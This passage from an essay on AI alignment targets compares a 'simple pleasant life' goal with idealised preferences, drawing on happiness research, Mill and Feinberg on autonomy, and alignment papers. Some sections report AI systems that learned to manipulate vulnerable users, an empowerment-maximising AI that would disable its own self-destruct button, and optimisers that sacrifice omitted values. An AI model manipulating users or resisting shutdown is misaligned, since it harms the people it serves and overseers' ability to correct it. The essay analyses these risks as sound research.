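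In one respect, the scores probably understate what the simple-life target could achieve, because some of these communities struggle to meet basic needs and many have suffered oppression. An AI could remove some of the worst things in these people's lives by curing their children's infections and preventing neighbours from seizing their land.

However, some of the closeness may depend on hardship. People who need their neighbours to get through a bad harvest have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. The Amish generally rely on each other instead of commercial insurance, and they restrict car ownership partly because cars would scatter the community. If an AI met every practical need, the dinners and barn-raisings might gradually stop, and the AI would then have to restore the company people had lost. Existing surveys can't show how likely this is, because no community has ever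 had such help.

### Do people stay when they can leave?

If a simple communal life is good, we would expect people who have it to keep it when they can choose. Most Amish people do. Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt estimate in *The Amish* (2013) that about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults.

Leaving is hard, though. Amish children usually finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14, and nearly everyone they know belongs to the church. Members who leave after baptism may face shunning, in which relatives and friends restrict their dealings with them. Those who leave before baptism usually avoid this, so leaving is easiest in the late teens, before people know much about life outside. The strictest Amish groups also tend to keep more of their children than the more liberal ones. This may be because strictness makes for a better community or because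 it makes leaving harder, and we can't tell which from retention rates alone.

The kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, are a useful contrast because their members were well educated and spoke the same language as everyone around them, so they could leave more easily. A traditional kibbutz provided much of what the simple-life target includes, such as housing, medical care and meals in a common dining hall, and its members shared their income equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky shows in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018) that the more educated and skilled members, who could earn more elsewhere, were more likely to leave. Leaving still meant giving up any share of the common property. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, many kibbutzim had less to offer and more people left. By about 2010, roughly 70% of the kibbutzim had given up equal pay.

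Kibbutzim tended to lose members like Ana, but the people who left were leaving an economic arrangement as well as a way of life. An engineer might have loved the dining hall and still resented earning the same as the dishwasher. An AI that made everyone secure would weaken the financial motive, but security alone wouldn't stop people from leaving to use their abilities.

It is hard to tell whether people like her are happier for having left, because those who leave differ from those who stay. A lottery avoids this problem. New Zealand admits a quota of Tongans each year by ballot, and *Miserable Migrants?* (2015), by Steven Stillman, John Gibson and colleagues, compared winners who moved with applicants who lost. The migrants earned far more and their mental health improved, but their happiness declined. Looking back, they judged that their welfare had risen since the move, although the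 comparison with the losing applicants showed no such rise.

This study is the best evidence that people in real life do what Ana does: leave a close community for something they want and end up less happy in at least one sense. It also shows that whether they end up less happy depends heavily on how you measure happiness. Everyone in the study had applied to go, so it can't show what would happen to people who had never thought of leaving.

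### Choosing the less happy option

Ana knows she would be less satisfied among mathematicians but would go anyway. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested how often ordinary people would make a similar choice. It surveyed 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. In one scenario, people compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. For each scenario, most participants said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

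The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. When they didn't, the mismatches usually ran in one direction.

| Choice | Who answered | Mismatch in the more common direction | Mismatch in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | National sample | 7% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money | 1% |
| Friends or income | Denver patients | 14% expected to be happier near friends but chose the money | 2% |
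| Sociable or selective college | Cornell students | 22% expected to be happier at the sociable college but chose the selective one | 3% |
| Passion or practical career | Cornell students | 35% expected to be happier following their passion but chose the practical career | 3% |
| Apple or orange | Cornell students | 3% expected to be happier with the apple but chose the orange | 2% |

The Cornell figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way. The fruit choice was a check on the method, since people have little reason to choose an apple except that they would enjoy it more.

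To find out what people were giving up happiness for, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of the students' preferences. A one-point increase on its seven-point scale went with an increase of 0.46 on a six-point scale of how strongly the student preferred an option. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness mattered less in decisions the students considered important. In the choice between passion and a practical career, it explained only 24% of the variation in their preferences, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

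Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, and 23% thought they might regret one. The main results hardly changed when the researchers left these students out. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that Benjamin and his colleagues came to question whether such choices are errors, since even very well-informed people don't always put happiness first.

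The 83% depends partly on the method. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and expected happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so asking the same person both questions probably exaggerates the conflict. But a single version of a scenario can miss people who would give up happiness on different terms. Some Denver patients saw three versions of a choice between an easier life and lasting fame, each with a different income. On average, 12% made a choice that didn't match their expected happiness in a given version, but among those whose answers were consistent across the three incomes, 22% did so at least once. All the choices were also hypothetical, and it is easier to give up sleep in a survey than in real life.

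### Errors in predicting happiness

Benjamin and colleagues measured how happy people expected to be, and such expectations are often wrong. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their tenure decision, and compared the answers with the happiness of people whose tenure had already been decided. The professors overestimated how much difference the decision would make. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university assigned them to halls of residence at random. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable hall than in an undesirable one, but a year later both groups were about equally happy. When making their predictions, the students had thought too much about the buildings and too little about the people they would live with.

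Some of this research may overstate the error. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that when people are asked how they will feel after an event, they tend to predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. A professor can be bitterly disappointed about being denied tenure and still feel happy in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. The size of the error is uncertain, but few psychologists would claim that people predict their feelings accurately.

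People can also be too attached to what they have. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited people struggling with a decision to let a virtual coin toss settle it. Those whose toss came out in favour of a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, were more likely to make one. Six months later they were happier on average than those whose toss came out in favour of carrying on as before. The participants were already undecided, so the result doesn't show that contented villagers would be happier if they made a change. But it suggests that some people who stay put would be happier if they left.

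Other people's experience can help us predict what we will enjoy. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him predicted more accurately than those who had seen his profile and photograph, although most of the women expected the profile to be more useful. An AI could similarly tell Ana how people like her felt after leaving similar villages. She might then have to imagine less than the philosophers' fully informed advisor does.

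### What this means for the two targets

The 17% of mismatched answers doesn't measure how often the two targets would conflict, because the simple-life target doesn't require the AI to make people as happy as possible. Consider 100 Cornell students choosing a college. Going by the survey, 75 would choose the selective one, but only 56 would expect to be happier there. If reflection didn't change their minds, an AI with the idealised-preference target would help all 75 to go. An AI that maximised happiness, and accepted the students' predictions, would send 56 to the selective college and 44 to the sociable one, against the wishes of 25 students. An AI with the simple-life target would let them all decide for themselves, provided that at either college they were likely to have friends and to be safe, healthy and contented enough.

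For ordinary people with decent lives, the two targets would therefore often lead to the same choices. The AI aiming at idealised preferences would do more to inform people. This would matter most in decisions about education, work and where to live, where people care about more than happiness and know least about what each option would be like. Better information would sometimes also make them happier. Ben, for example, doesn't know that he would love the cello, and he would be happier if he found out.

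Even with better information, people would not always choose what makes them happiest. Some students would still choose the selective college after hearing from lonely graduates, and Ana would still leave her village.

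## Does it matter that people choose their own lives?

An AI that could foresee Ana's decision could move her to the city without waiting for her to make it. Or it could keep her in the village because her days there are more pleasant. Most people would dislike both, since Ana wouldn't be the one deciding. There are several reasons to want her to decide, but some of them are much weaker if the AI knows Ana better than she knows herself.

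### Why let people choose?

The most familiar reason to let people choose their own lives is that they know their own business best. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so when society interferes in someone's private life, it will probably interfere wrongly. This argument depends on people making fewer mistakes about their own lives than others would, and a superintelligence could make fewer than they do. If choosing is only a means to welfare, and the AI predicts Ana's feelings more accurately than she does, she has little reason to plan her own life rather than let the AI plan it.

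Mill also thought that choosing was part of living well. He believed that people use their perception, judgement and moral feeling only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, grow stronger with use. He admitted that others might guide someone who never chose onto a good path and out of harm's way, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. If Mill is right, the AI's better knowledge doesn't make Ana's choice pointless, any more than a stronger chess player makes it pointless for her to play. But choosing is then only one good among several, and the AI could still overrule her to prevent something bad enough. The AI might also sometimes need to withhold an answer, as teachers do, because Ana would hardly use her judgement if she followed a perfect recommendation every morning.

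Other philosophers think people have a right to run their own lives even when they do it badly. Mill said he would not rely on any right independent of utility, but Joel Feinberg defended one in *Harm to Self* (1986), comparing a person's authority over her life to a state's sovereignty over its territory. A country can govern itself badly without giving a wiser neighbour the right to take over. On this view, the AI has to let Ana leave even if it knows her well enough to be 99% sure she will regret it, though it may tell her so first.

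Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. A superintelligence would nearly always have time to warn people, so this example does little to justify restraining them. It does even less in Ana's case, because an informed Ana already knows what she would lose by leaving.

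Some people might want to let the AI decide everything for them. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. His objection is weaker against relying on an AI if the arrangement is easy to end. Someone who asks the AI every morning what to do can stop asking, unless he has forgotten how to manage without it.

### Are more options better?

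In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron disputes the assumption that people do best when they have as much freedom as possible to shape their lives. He argues that people make systematic mistakes in pursuing happiness and may not know how they feel now. A person can get so used to the whine of a faulty refrigerator that she notices her headache only when the noise stops. Haybron also thinks welfare may depend less on people's options than on their surroundings. In a good setting, people spend time with friends and get enough rest without having to make wise decisions.

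Haybron's view supports aiming for a simple pleasant life. If he is right, an AI would do more for most people by giving them quiet streets and unhurried work than by showing them 10,000 possible careers.

A choice that makes someone less happy isn't always a mistake, as the students who preferred the selective college show. This is a more helpful reply than the common one, that the officials who would choose for people make mistakes too, which works well against a government but poorly against a superintelligence. Ana is also choosing between two sets of surroundings, so she can use Haybron's argument to decide what to look at, such as whom she would eat with, but she still has to choose. In most cases an AI can improve a place without stopping people from leaving it. Some communities do stay close by restricting what their members may do, but this is easier to accept if people are free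 to leave.

Haybron's argument is also about what is good for people. If Ana has a claim to choose even when she chooses badly, evidence that she chooses badly doesn't weaken that claim.

### Predicting a choice and letting someone make it

Satisfying people's idealised preferences is different from letting them choose, though the two can sound the same. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, define the "will of humanity" as everyone's considered preferences across all possible futures. They argue that making powerful systems pursue it amounts to letting humanity choose its own future. The difference is fairly small in their scheme, because they want to learn what people think by having them deliberate. It is much larger if the AI works out by itself what people would have said.

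Suppose an AI correctly predicts how everyone in a country would vote for president, cancels the election and installs the winner. The country gets the president it would have elected, but nobody has voted, and people can remove the president only by asking the AI for another prediction. Ana is in the same position if the AI moves her while she sleeps, however accurate its prediction.

A defender of the target will say that Ana's idealised preferences include preferences about how things happen. If she would want to make the decision herself, an AI that moves her in her sleep has ignored part of what she wants. This is a good reply, and such preferences probably protect most people from being moved in their sleep. But they protect choice only as far as people would want it protected. Suppose that Ana, left to herself, would dither for ten years, and that a fully informed Ana would rather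 be moved tonight than lose those years. The AI then moves her tonight. On Feinberg's view this wrongs her, because the actual Ana never agreed to it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control in real conversations with chatbots, makes a similar distinction. It measures empowerment by whether a person can perceive, evaluate and respond to her situation, not by whether the world ends up matching her values.

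The simple-life specification protects choice more directly, because one of its five conditions is that Ana decides where she lives and whom she sees. The AI can't move her in her sleep, whatever it predicts. But it doesn't have to tell her that mathematics departments exist, so she may never think of going to one, even though she is free to.

### Mars, ants and a moral zoo

Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009) is about an AI that is nearly right. A married man wakes up next to a beautiful stranger. The AI explains that it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to Venus, and has made each of them an ideal new partner, because these partners can make them happier than men and women can make each other. Its maker gave it over a hundred precautions, including that it will die if 90% of humanity wants it dead, and it expects this to happen soon.

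The man may well be happy on Mars eventually, so an AI that aimed only at contentment could do what this one does. The simple-life specification rules this out, since he can't decide where he lives or go back to his wife. An AI with the idealised-preference target would presumably leave most couples alone too. But a few couples might prefer, on reflection, to part and start again on different planets. Even if the AI moved only those couples and was right about all of them, they would wake up without having had a chance to talk it over or say goodbye.

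In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a harder case, in which the people the AI serves can't understand their options. He imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants as a superintelligence might serve us. In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. When a fungus attacks the colonies, the humans can do nothing, because they can't explain infectious disease to an ant. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

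Two of the memoirs resemble the targets compared here. In one, the Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that nobody may alter. Humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the colonies on Earth, but the ants don't know what a planet is. Conitzer suggests the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if that required slightly different hills. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would want to travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Nobody can ask the ants, and the Council's members disagree. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, since an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant.

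Ana can understand what a mathematician does, so the AI can ask her and doesn't need a council. Even when people can't follow the details, they can often agree to the purpose. A patient who knows nothing about fungi can understand that a drug will probably save her life, and agree to take it. The AI has to predict what people would choose, instead of asking them, only when they can't understand even the purpose or can't be consulted in time. Those cases might become common if a superintelligence has options that nobody has ever imagined, but they don't justify moving Ana.

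The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold worry that a superintelligence would restrict what people do to each other. Humans often treat one another badly, so Price and Vold think a safe superintelligence would have to be morally better than its makers. It would then discourage some things people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold call this the "destination problem", and ask whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo", where the AI might be so good at its job that nobody notices the restrictions.

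They admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, and give slavery and child labour as examples. Mill would agree, since his principle lets society stop people from harming others, but it doesn't let society steer Ana away from mathematics for her own good. Unnoticed limits are a problem in either case, because people can't object to a rule they don't know about. If an AI openly refuses to help someone cheat a foreigner, he can complain and campaign against the rule, but he can't do that if the AI quietly arranges for him never to meet a foreigner.

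### An AI that changes what people want

The man on Mars hates the arrangement now but may be glad of it in a year. An AI that serves his preferences needs to know which of them to serve, and it can partly influence what they become. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which each action of the AI can alter both the world and the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Let *r*(*m*, *t*) be the score that a person in state of mind *m* gives to what happens at step *t*. She may score the same event differently in different states of mind, so the AI needs a rule for which score to use.

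In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now gives this a score of −100. Once converted, he gives each further theory +100. The three simplest rules lead to different behaviour:

| Whose preferences count | What the AI adds up over all steps | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Those held before the change | *r*(mind at the start, *t*) | Leaves him alone. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. |
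| Those held at each moment | *r*(mind at step *t*, *t*) | Converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. |
| Those held after the change | *r*(mind at the end, *t*) | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob does all the scoring. |

The first rule can fix people's opinions permanently and make people miserable, even though it looks the safest. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that follows his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however much he comes to dislike it.

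Under the first rule, Ana should stay, because she does not yet want to leave. The third rule hardly helps, since she would probably be glad of whichever life she ended up with. If anything, it favours the life that leaves her easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. They class CEV as a "privileged reward" approach, which picks one set of preferences as the correct one and judges everything by it. They see nothing wrong with this if the choice is a good one, but choosing requires a moral judgement. An AI with this goal might still push the actual person away from the preferences it treats as correct, as happens to Derek.

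A further difficulty for idealised preferences is that the AI can influence them. What Ana would want on reflection depends on who she is when the reflection starts. If the AI works out her idealised preferences again every year, it can influence the answer by changing her in the meantime. If it works them out only once, it avoids this problem but can't take account of what she learns or how she changes later.

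The most cautious of the eight rules lets the AI act only if the person, in every state of mind they could come to have, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Curing Clara would presumably pass this test. Moving Ana would fail it if the contented villager rates moving below staying. In Bob's case, the AI can do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about being changed, such as Fred's wish to become a man who hates nobody. This is a serious gap, because such a wish is often the best reason to think a change is legitimate.

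Later experiments have found this problem in existing AI systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest.

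*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes a person's values from her picture of reality, which the earlier model combines into a single "state of mind". A person can act on values that are entirely her own while having badly distorted beliefs about the world. Suppose an AI tells Ana that mathematicians never see their families, and she stays at home because she loves hers. Her reason is sincere, but the AI has still made the decision for her. Correcting her false belief is much less controversial than deciding which of two sets of values is really hers.

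### Human power as the target

Another response is to have the AI aim at people's ability to choose instead of guessing what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that tries to make each person able to reach a wide range of goals she might come to have, without knowing or trying to learn her actual goals.

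For each possible goal *g*, the AI estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that Ana would reach it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for how other people behave. It then squares these probabilities and adds them up:

*X* = *V*(*g*₁)² + *V*(*g*₂)² + …

Ana's power is log₂ *X*, measured in bits. Suppose she could stay in the village, study mathematics, fish or train as a nurse, and was certain to succeed at whichever she chose. Then *X* = 4 and she has 2 bits of power. If she had only a 50% chance at each, *X* would be 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power would be 0. Squaring the probabilities makes the AI prefer options that Ana can rely on.

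The AI takes into account that people sometimes choose wrongly, so it doesn't offer them as many options as possible. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is about *e*^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option she wants. For β = 3, that is about 19.

To combine people's power, the AI adds up 1/*X* for everyone and tries to keep the sum low, which gives priority to people with few options. Suppose Ana and Ben have two guaranteed options each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away one of Ana's options and gives Ben a million more, the sum rises to just over 1, so the AI won't do it. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure this way to protect a person's last real choice.

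This protection fails when enough other people stand to gain. If Clara also has two options, the sum starts at 1.5. Taking one of Ana's options and giving Ben and Clara a million each reduces it to about 1, so the AI does it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which derives a revised measure from a list of axioms, gives the general result. If the AI adds up 1/*X*^ξ instead of 1/*X*, it won't take away a person's last choice between two options to benefit up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with two. Protecting Ana's choice against gains to eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33.

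So far the evidence that such an AI would behave well is mostly theoretical. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested a simple version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot didn't know what the goal was. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, as the theory predicts. But the test involved only one person, so it couldn't show how the robot would handle a conflict between people.

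This kind of goal is most likely to cause trouble when people's aims conflict. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over her surroundings while a bystander pursued his own goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids. These assistants ignored the bystander completely, whereas Heitzig and Potham's AI would take him into account. The study therefore supports Heitzig and Potham's decision to include everyone, but it doesn't show that their way of doing so works.

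Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other weaknesses. Their AI might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped everyone coordinate. It might gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use. It would probably let people pause it, but would usually disable a self-destruct button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. That would deny people one of the most important choices they could have, even though the AI is meant to keep them in control. The AI in Yudkowsky's story at least dies if enough people want it to.

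The measure also doesn't include how anyone feels. An AI that followed it would presumably tell Ana about mathematics, help her qualify and keep her place in the village open, which is a good way to treat her. But if she were lonely in both places, that would matter to the AI only so far as it reduced what she could do. The measure also gives every possible goal equal weight, so being able to count blades of grass is worth as much as being able to see her friends. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gives more weight to goals that people probably have. That would make it more useful to Ana, but it would again be acting on guesses about what she wants.

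## What happens if either target is slightly wrong?

An AI that acts on guesses about what people want will sometimes guess wrong. Defenders of idealised preferences still tend to think these are the safer target, because the AI's makers don't have to bet on one idea of the good life. If the simple life is best, people would discover that on reflection, and the AI would give it to them.

### An argument that covers both cases

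Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If a simple pleasant life is best for people, accurate reflection would lead them to choose it.
2. If some other life is better for them, accurate reflection would lead them to choose that life instead.
3. An AI with the idealised-preference target gives people what accurate reflection would lead them to choose.
4. So people do at least as well under the idealised-preference target as under the simple-life target.

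One reason to doubt premise 1 is that people's values seem too complicated to lead to anything so plain. Arbital defines *complexity of value* as the idea that an AI would need a lot of data about what matters before it could act well without further consulting people. Creatures with such values might still settle for a village, a doctor and some friends. Wei Dai rejects the inference from complex values to complex outcomes in the title of a forum post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*.

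Ana may care about forty things, from fresh bread to her aunt's good opinion, and find that the village does better on the whole list than anywhere else. Her values might also be easy to satisfy, apart from one or two things she always wants more of, and those would determine how any spare resources are used. Simple standards can also have complicated results. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and it has produced orchids, octopuses and people.

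This objection therefore doesn't refute Premise 1. But if the simple life is best, the argument shows only that both targets lead to the same life. An AI that has to work out what people would want then has one more chance to make a mistake.

### What "accurate" has to mean

The argument depends on the word "accurate", which can mean two things. It could mean that reflection leads people to choose what is best for them. Premises 1 and 2 are then true by definition, but premise 3 is doubtful because nobody knows whether an AI could carry out such a process. It could also mean that the AI correctly works out what people would conclude if they knew more and thought for longer. A superintelligence might manage that where such conclusions exist, though some philosophers doubt that they do. But premises 1 and 2 are then doubtful, because people can know all the facts and still choose a life that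 is worse for them.

Ana's decision to nurse her father might be an example, and a hedonist would add the Cornell students who preferred the selective college. A defender can answer that people have good reasons for such choices, and that an AI should give them what they have most reason to want rather than what is best for them. That view is respectable, but under it Step 4 no longer implies that people would be better off, and a hedonist who favours the simple life has no reason to accept that step.

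The premises also treat people as if they would choose together. If 70% of a valley's residents would, on reflection, choose to replace its villages with a city, the other 30% may lose the life that was best for them, even if the AI predicted everyone's wishes correctly. This affects the collective form of the target much more than the individual form, under which Ana can leave while her neighbours stay.

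Even a small chance of error can reverse the argument if the errors are bad enough. Let *b* be the value of the best life, *s* the value of the simple life and *e* the value of what people get if the AI extrapolates wrongly. If the AI gets it right with probability *q*, idealised preferences are the better bet when

*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *e* > *s*, or equivalently *q* > (*s* − *e*) / (*b* − *e*).

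Suppose the best life is worth 10 and the simple life 8. If an error in aiming at the best life leaves people with 0, the AI has to be right more than 80% of the time for that aim to have the higher expected value. If an error leaves them with −100, it has to be right more than 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the comparison unfairly favours the simple life because it allows for errors about the best life but assumes that the AI's makers described the simple life correctly.

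### Leaving one thing off the list

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of these values but lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Elsewhere he compares a goal that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of ten digits correct, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

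Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, uses "value fragility" for a more cautious claim, that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The claim applies only to something that pushes very hard for its goal, and it leaves open whether the other direction is worthless.

If value were as fragile as a phone number, where one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, idealised preferences would be a risky target too. Ana's values differ slightly from Ben's, so a world built to suit Ben perfectly might be almost worthless to her. Some of Yudkowsky's critics point out that most people would be fairly comfortable if their best friend became superintelligent, although no two friends have quite the same values. However, a friend usually cares about the same things as you do and gives them different weights, whereas the mind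 without boredom is missing one of those values, which can do far more damage than weighting it wrongly.

According to Arbital, the missing item would not survive just because it helps with the others. Free people are often happier, so an AI that cared only about happiness might keep them free, but only until it found something that worked better. Arbital argues that such an AI would look for the best way to produce happiness, not just a good way, and would end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

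### A theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of these features, and the robot keeps improving the world by that standard for as long as it can.

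Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to increase something the goal counts, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between health, contentment, company and learning, and its AI counts only the first three. The best division gives 25 units to each. The AI instead takes everything from learning, perhaps by turning schools and mathematics departments into clinics and cafés, and gives 33.3 units to each of the others. The loss depends on how the four goods combine:

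| Total value is | With all four goods counted | With learning left out |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the square roots | 4 × √25 = 20 | 3 × √33.3 ≈ 17.3 |
| the product | 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 | 33.3 × 33.3 × 33.3 × 0 = 0 |

The AI does the same thing in both rows. If the values are added, people lose about 13%, because better health and company make up for most of what they have lost. With ten goods and one left out, they would lose about 5%. If the values are multiplied, nothing can make up for a missing good. Whether value over the whole future behaves more like a sum or a product is a separate question.

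A wrong weight does much less harm in either case. If the AI counts all four goods but favours health, dividing the resources 40, 20, 20 and 20, the sum of the square roots is 19.7 out of a maximum of 20, and the product is 82% of its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the robot eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. One condition is that huge gains in some features can't indefinitely make up for huge losses in others. This holds, for instance, if the features contribute separately to welfare and each extra unit matters less and less compared with the resources it uses up. The other is that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

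The second condition determines how bad the outcome is. In the square-root example, learning can't fall below zero, so the loss is modest. Now suppose the omitted good is clean air, which can become much worse than absent. Suppose also that each unit below zero frees another unit of resources for the other goods and subtracts 1 from total value. If the air can fall to −10, the total is √330 − 10, or about 8.2. If it can fall to −100, the total is √600 − 100, or about −75.5. Scarcity gives the AI a reason to sacrifice whatever good its makers forgot, but the result is catastrophic only if life without that good is terrible.

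Later research on language models supports the general pattern, with qualifications. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) trained models to score well with an imperfect judge, and used a larger judge to stand in for human opinion. As training continued, the larger judge's scores rose and then fell. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that the result depends on how often the measurement is wildly wrong. If extreme errors are common enough, a system can get an enormous measured score with almost no real improvement. If they are rare and unrelated to real quality, more optimisation can still help. The judges they tested seemed to be the safer kind. Both papers study noisy measurements rather than targets that leave out something good, so neither shows how much an omission would matter.

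### Would it help to aim for enough?

The theorem assumes that more of anything the AI counts always raises its score. The simple-life specification sets thresholds instead, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Suppose the AI has to supply 20 units each of health, contentment and company. This uses 60 units and leaves 40 for people to spend as they like. If they spend them on learning, which the AI's makers forgot to include, the sum of the square roots is again 19.7, and the product is again 82% of its maximum.

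This works only if the thresholds are low enough to leave some units over. If the makers require 33 units of each good, people have one unit left for learning. The sum is still 18.2, but the product falls to 9% of its maximum.

A more serious worry is that the AI would build ever more elaborate defences around the village. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a general version, in which an AI with the modest goal of making at least one million paperclips never stops, because it might have miscounted and each extra paperclip makes success slightly more certain. In the example with four goods, an AI that had supplied 20 units of every good except learning could spend the remaining 40 on guards, spare hospitals and sensors. If these safeguards had no other value, the sum would fall to 13.4. People would get 17.3 from an AI that aims for as much as possible, because it turns the resources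 into things they value.

To avoid this, the specification lets the AI stop at 99% certainty. But in a population of eight billion, a 1% risk could leave 80 million people below the threshold on any one condition. If failures on the five conditions were independent, about 390 million people could fall short on at least one. The makers would naturally want a higher figure, but the higher it was, the less the AI would leave over.

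Bostrom also doubts that a stopping rule would make an AI choose modest means. A plan that makes success as certain as possible also makes it more than 99% certain, so the rule permits it, and the AI might choose it because it is the easiest plan to find. The makers would also have to limit what the AI may use, for example to 60 of the 100 units. This limit protects learning even if the makers forget to list it, so it may do more good than adding another item to the list.

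### Errors in working out what people would want

An AI that aims at idealised preferences doesn't work from a list, so its makers can't leave learning off the list by mistake. But they can still describe the process of reflection badly, or the AI can apply it badly. It might model Ana as slightly more adventurous than she is, or stop her imagined reflection a year before she would have changed her mind.

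Suppose the AI helps Ana move to the city and she is miserable there. When she complains, the AI answers that a better-informed Ana would be glad she went. For a small step like this, Ana could test the claim by spending a year in the mathematics department and then deciding whether she agrees. But if the AI's answer depends on ten thousand years of imagined reflection, nobody can check it without a second extrapolation, which might contain the same mistake.

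People could try several definitions of reflection and reject any that gave horrifying results. Arbital warns that a project that needed a dozen attempts would probably end up with the first definition whose flaws were all hidden, rather than one without flaws. Suppose that out of 100 possible definitions, 5 are sound, 20 have hidden flaws and 75 have obvious ones. If inspection removes all 75, 20 of the 25 that remain are still flawed.

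### Power for people who want to hurt others

The collective form of the target also needs a rule for combining people's wishes, and some rules reward malice. Arbital's article on CEV suggests a *parliamentary model*, adapted from Bostrom's proposal for handling moral uncertainty, in which everyone has a delegate who bargains over what the AI should do. This would let a minority protect something it cared about strongly. Vegans, for example, could probably protect animals, since few people would gain much from hurting them. In the original proposal, however, the delegates bargain as if one of them, chosen at random, would decide everything if they failed to agree.

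Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives the most power to people who want to harm others, and Yudkowsky accepted the point in his 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Other people value a good future at 1, nothing at all at 0 and the hell at −100. If the talks fail, each of them can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

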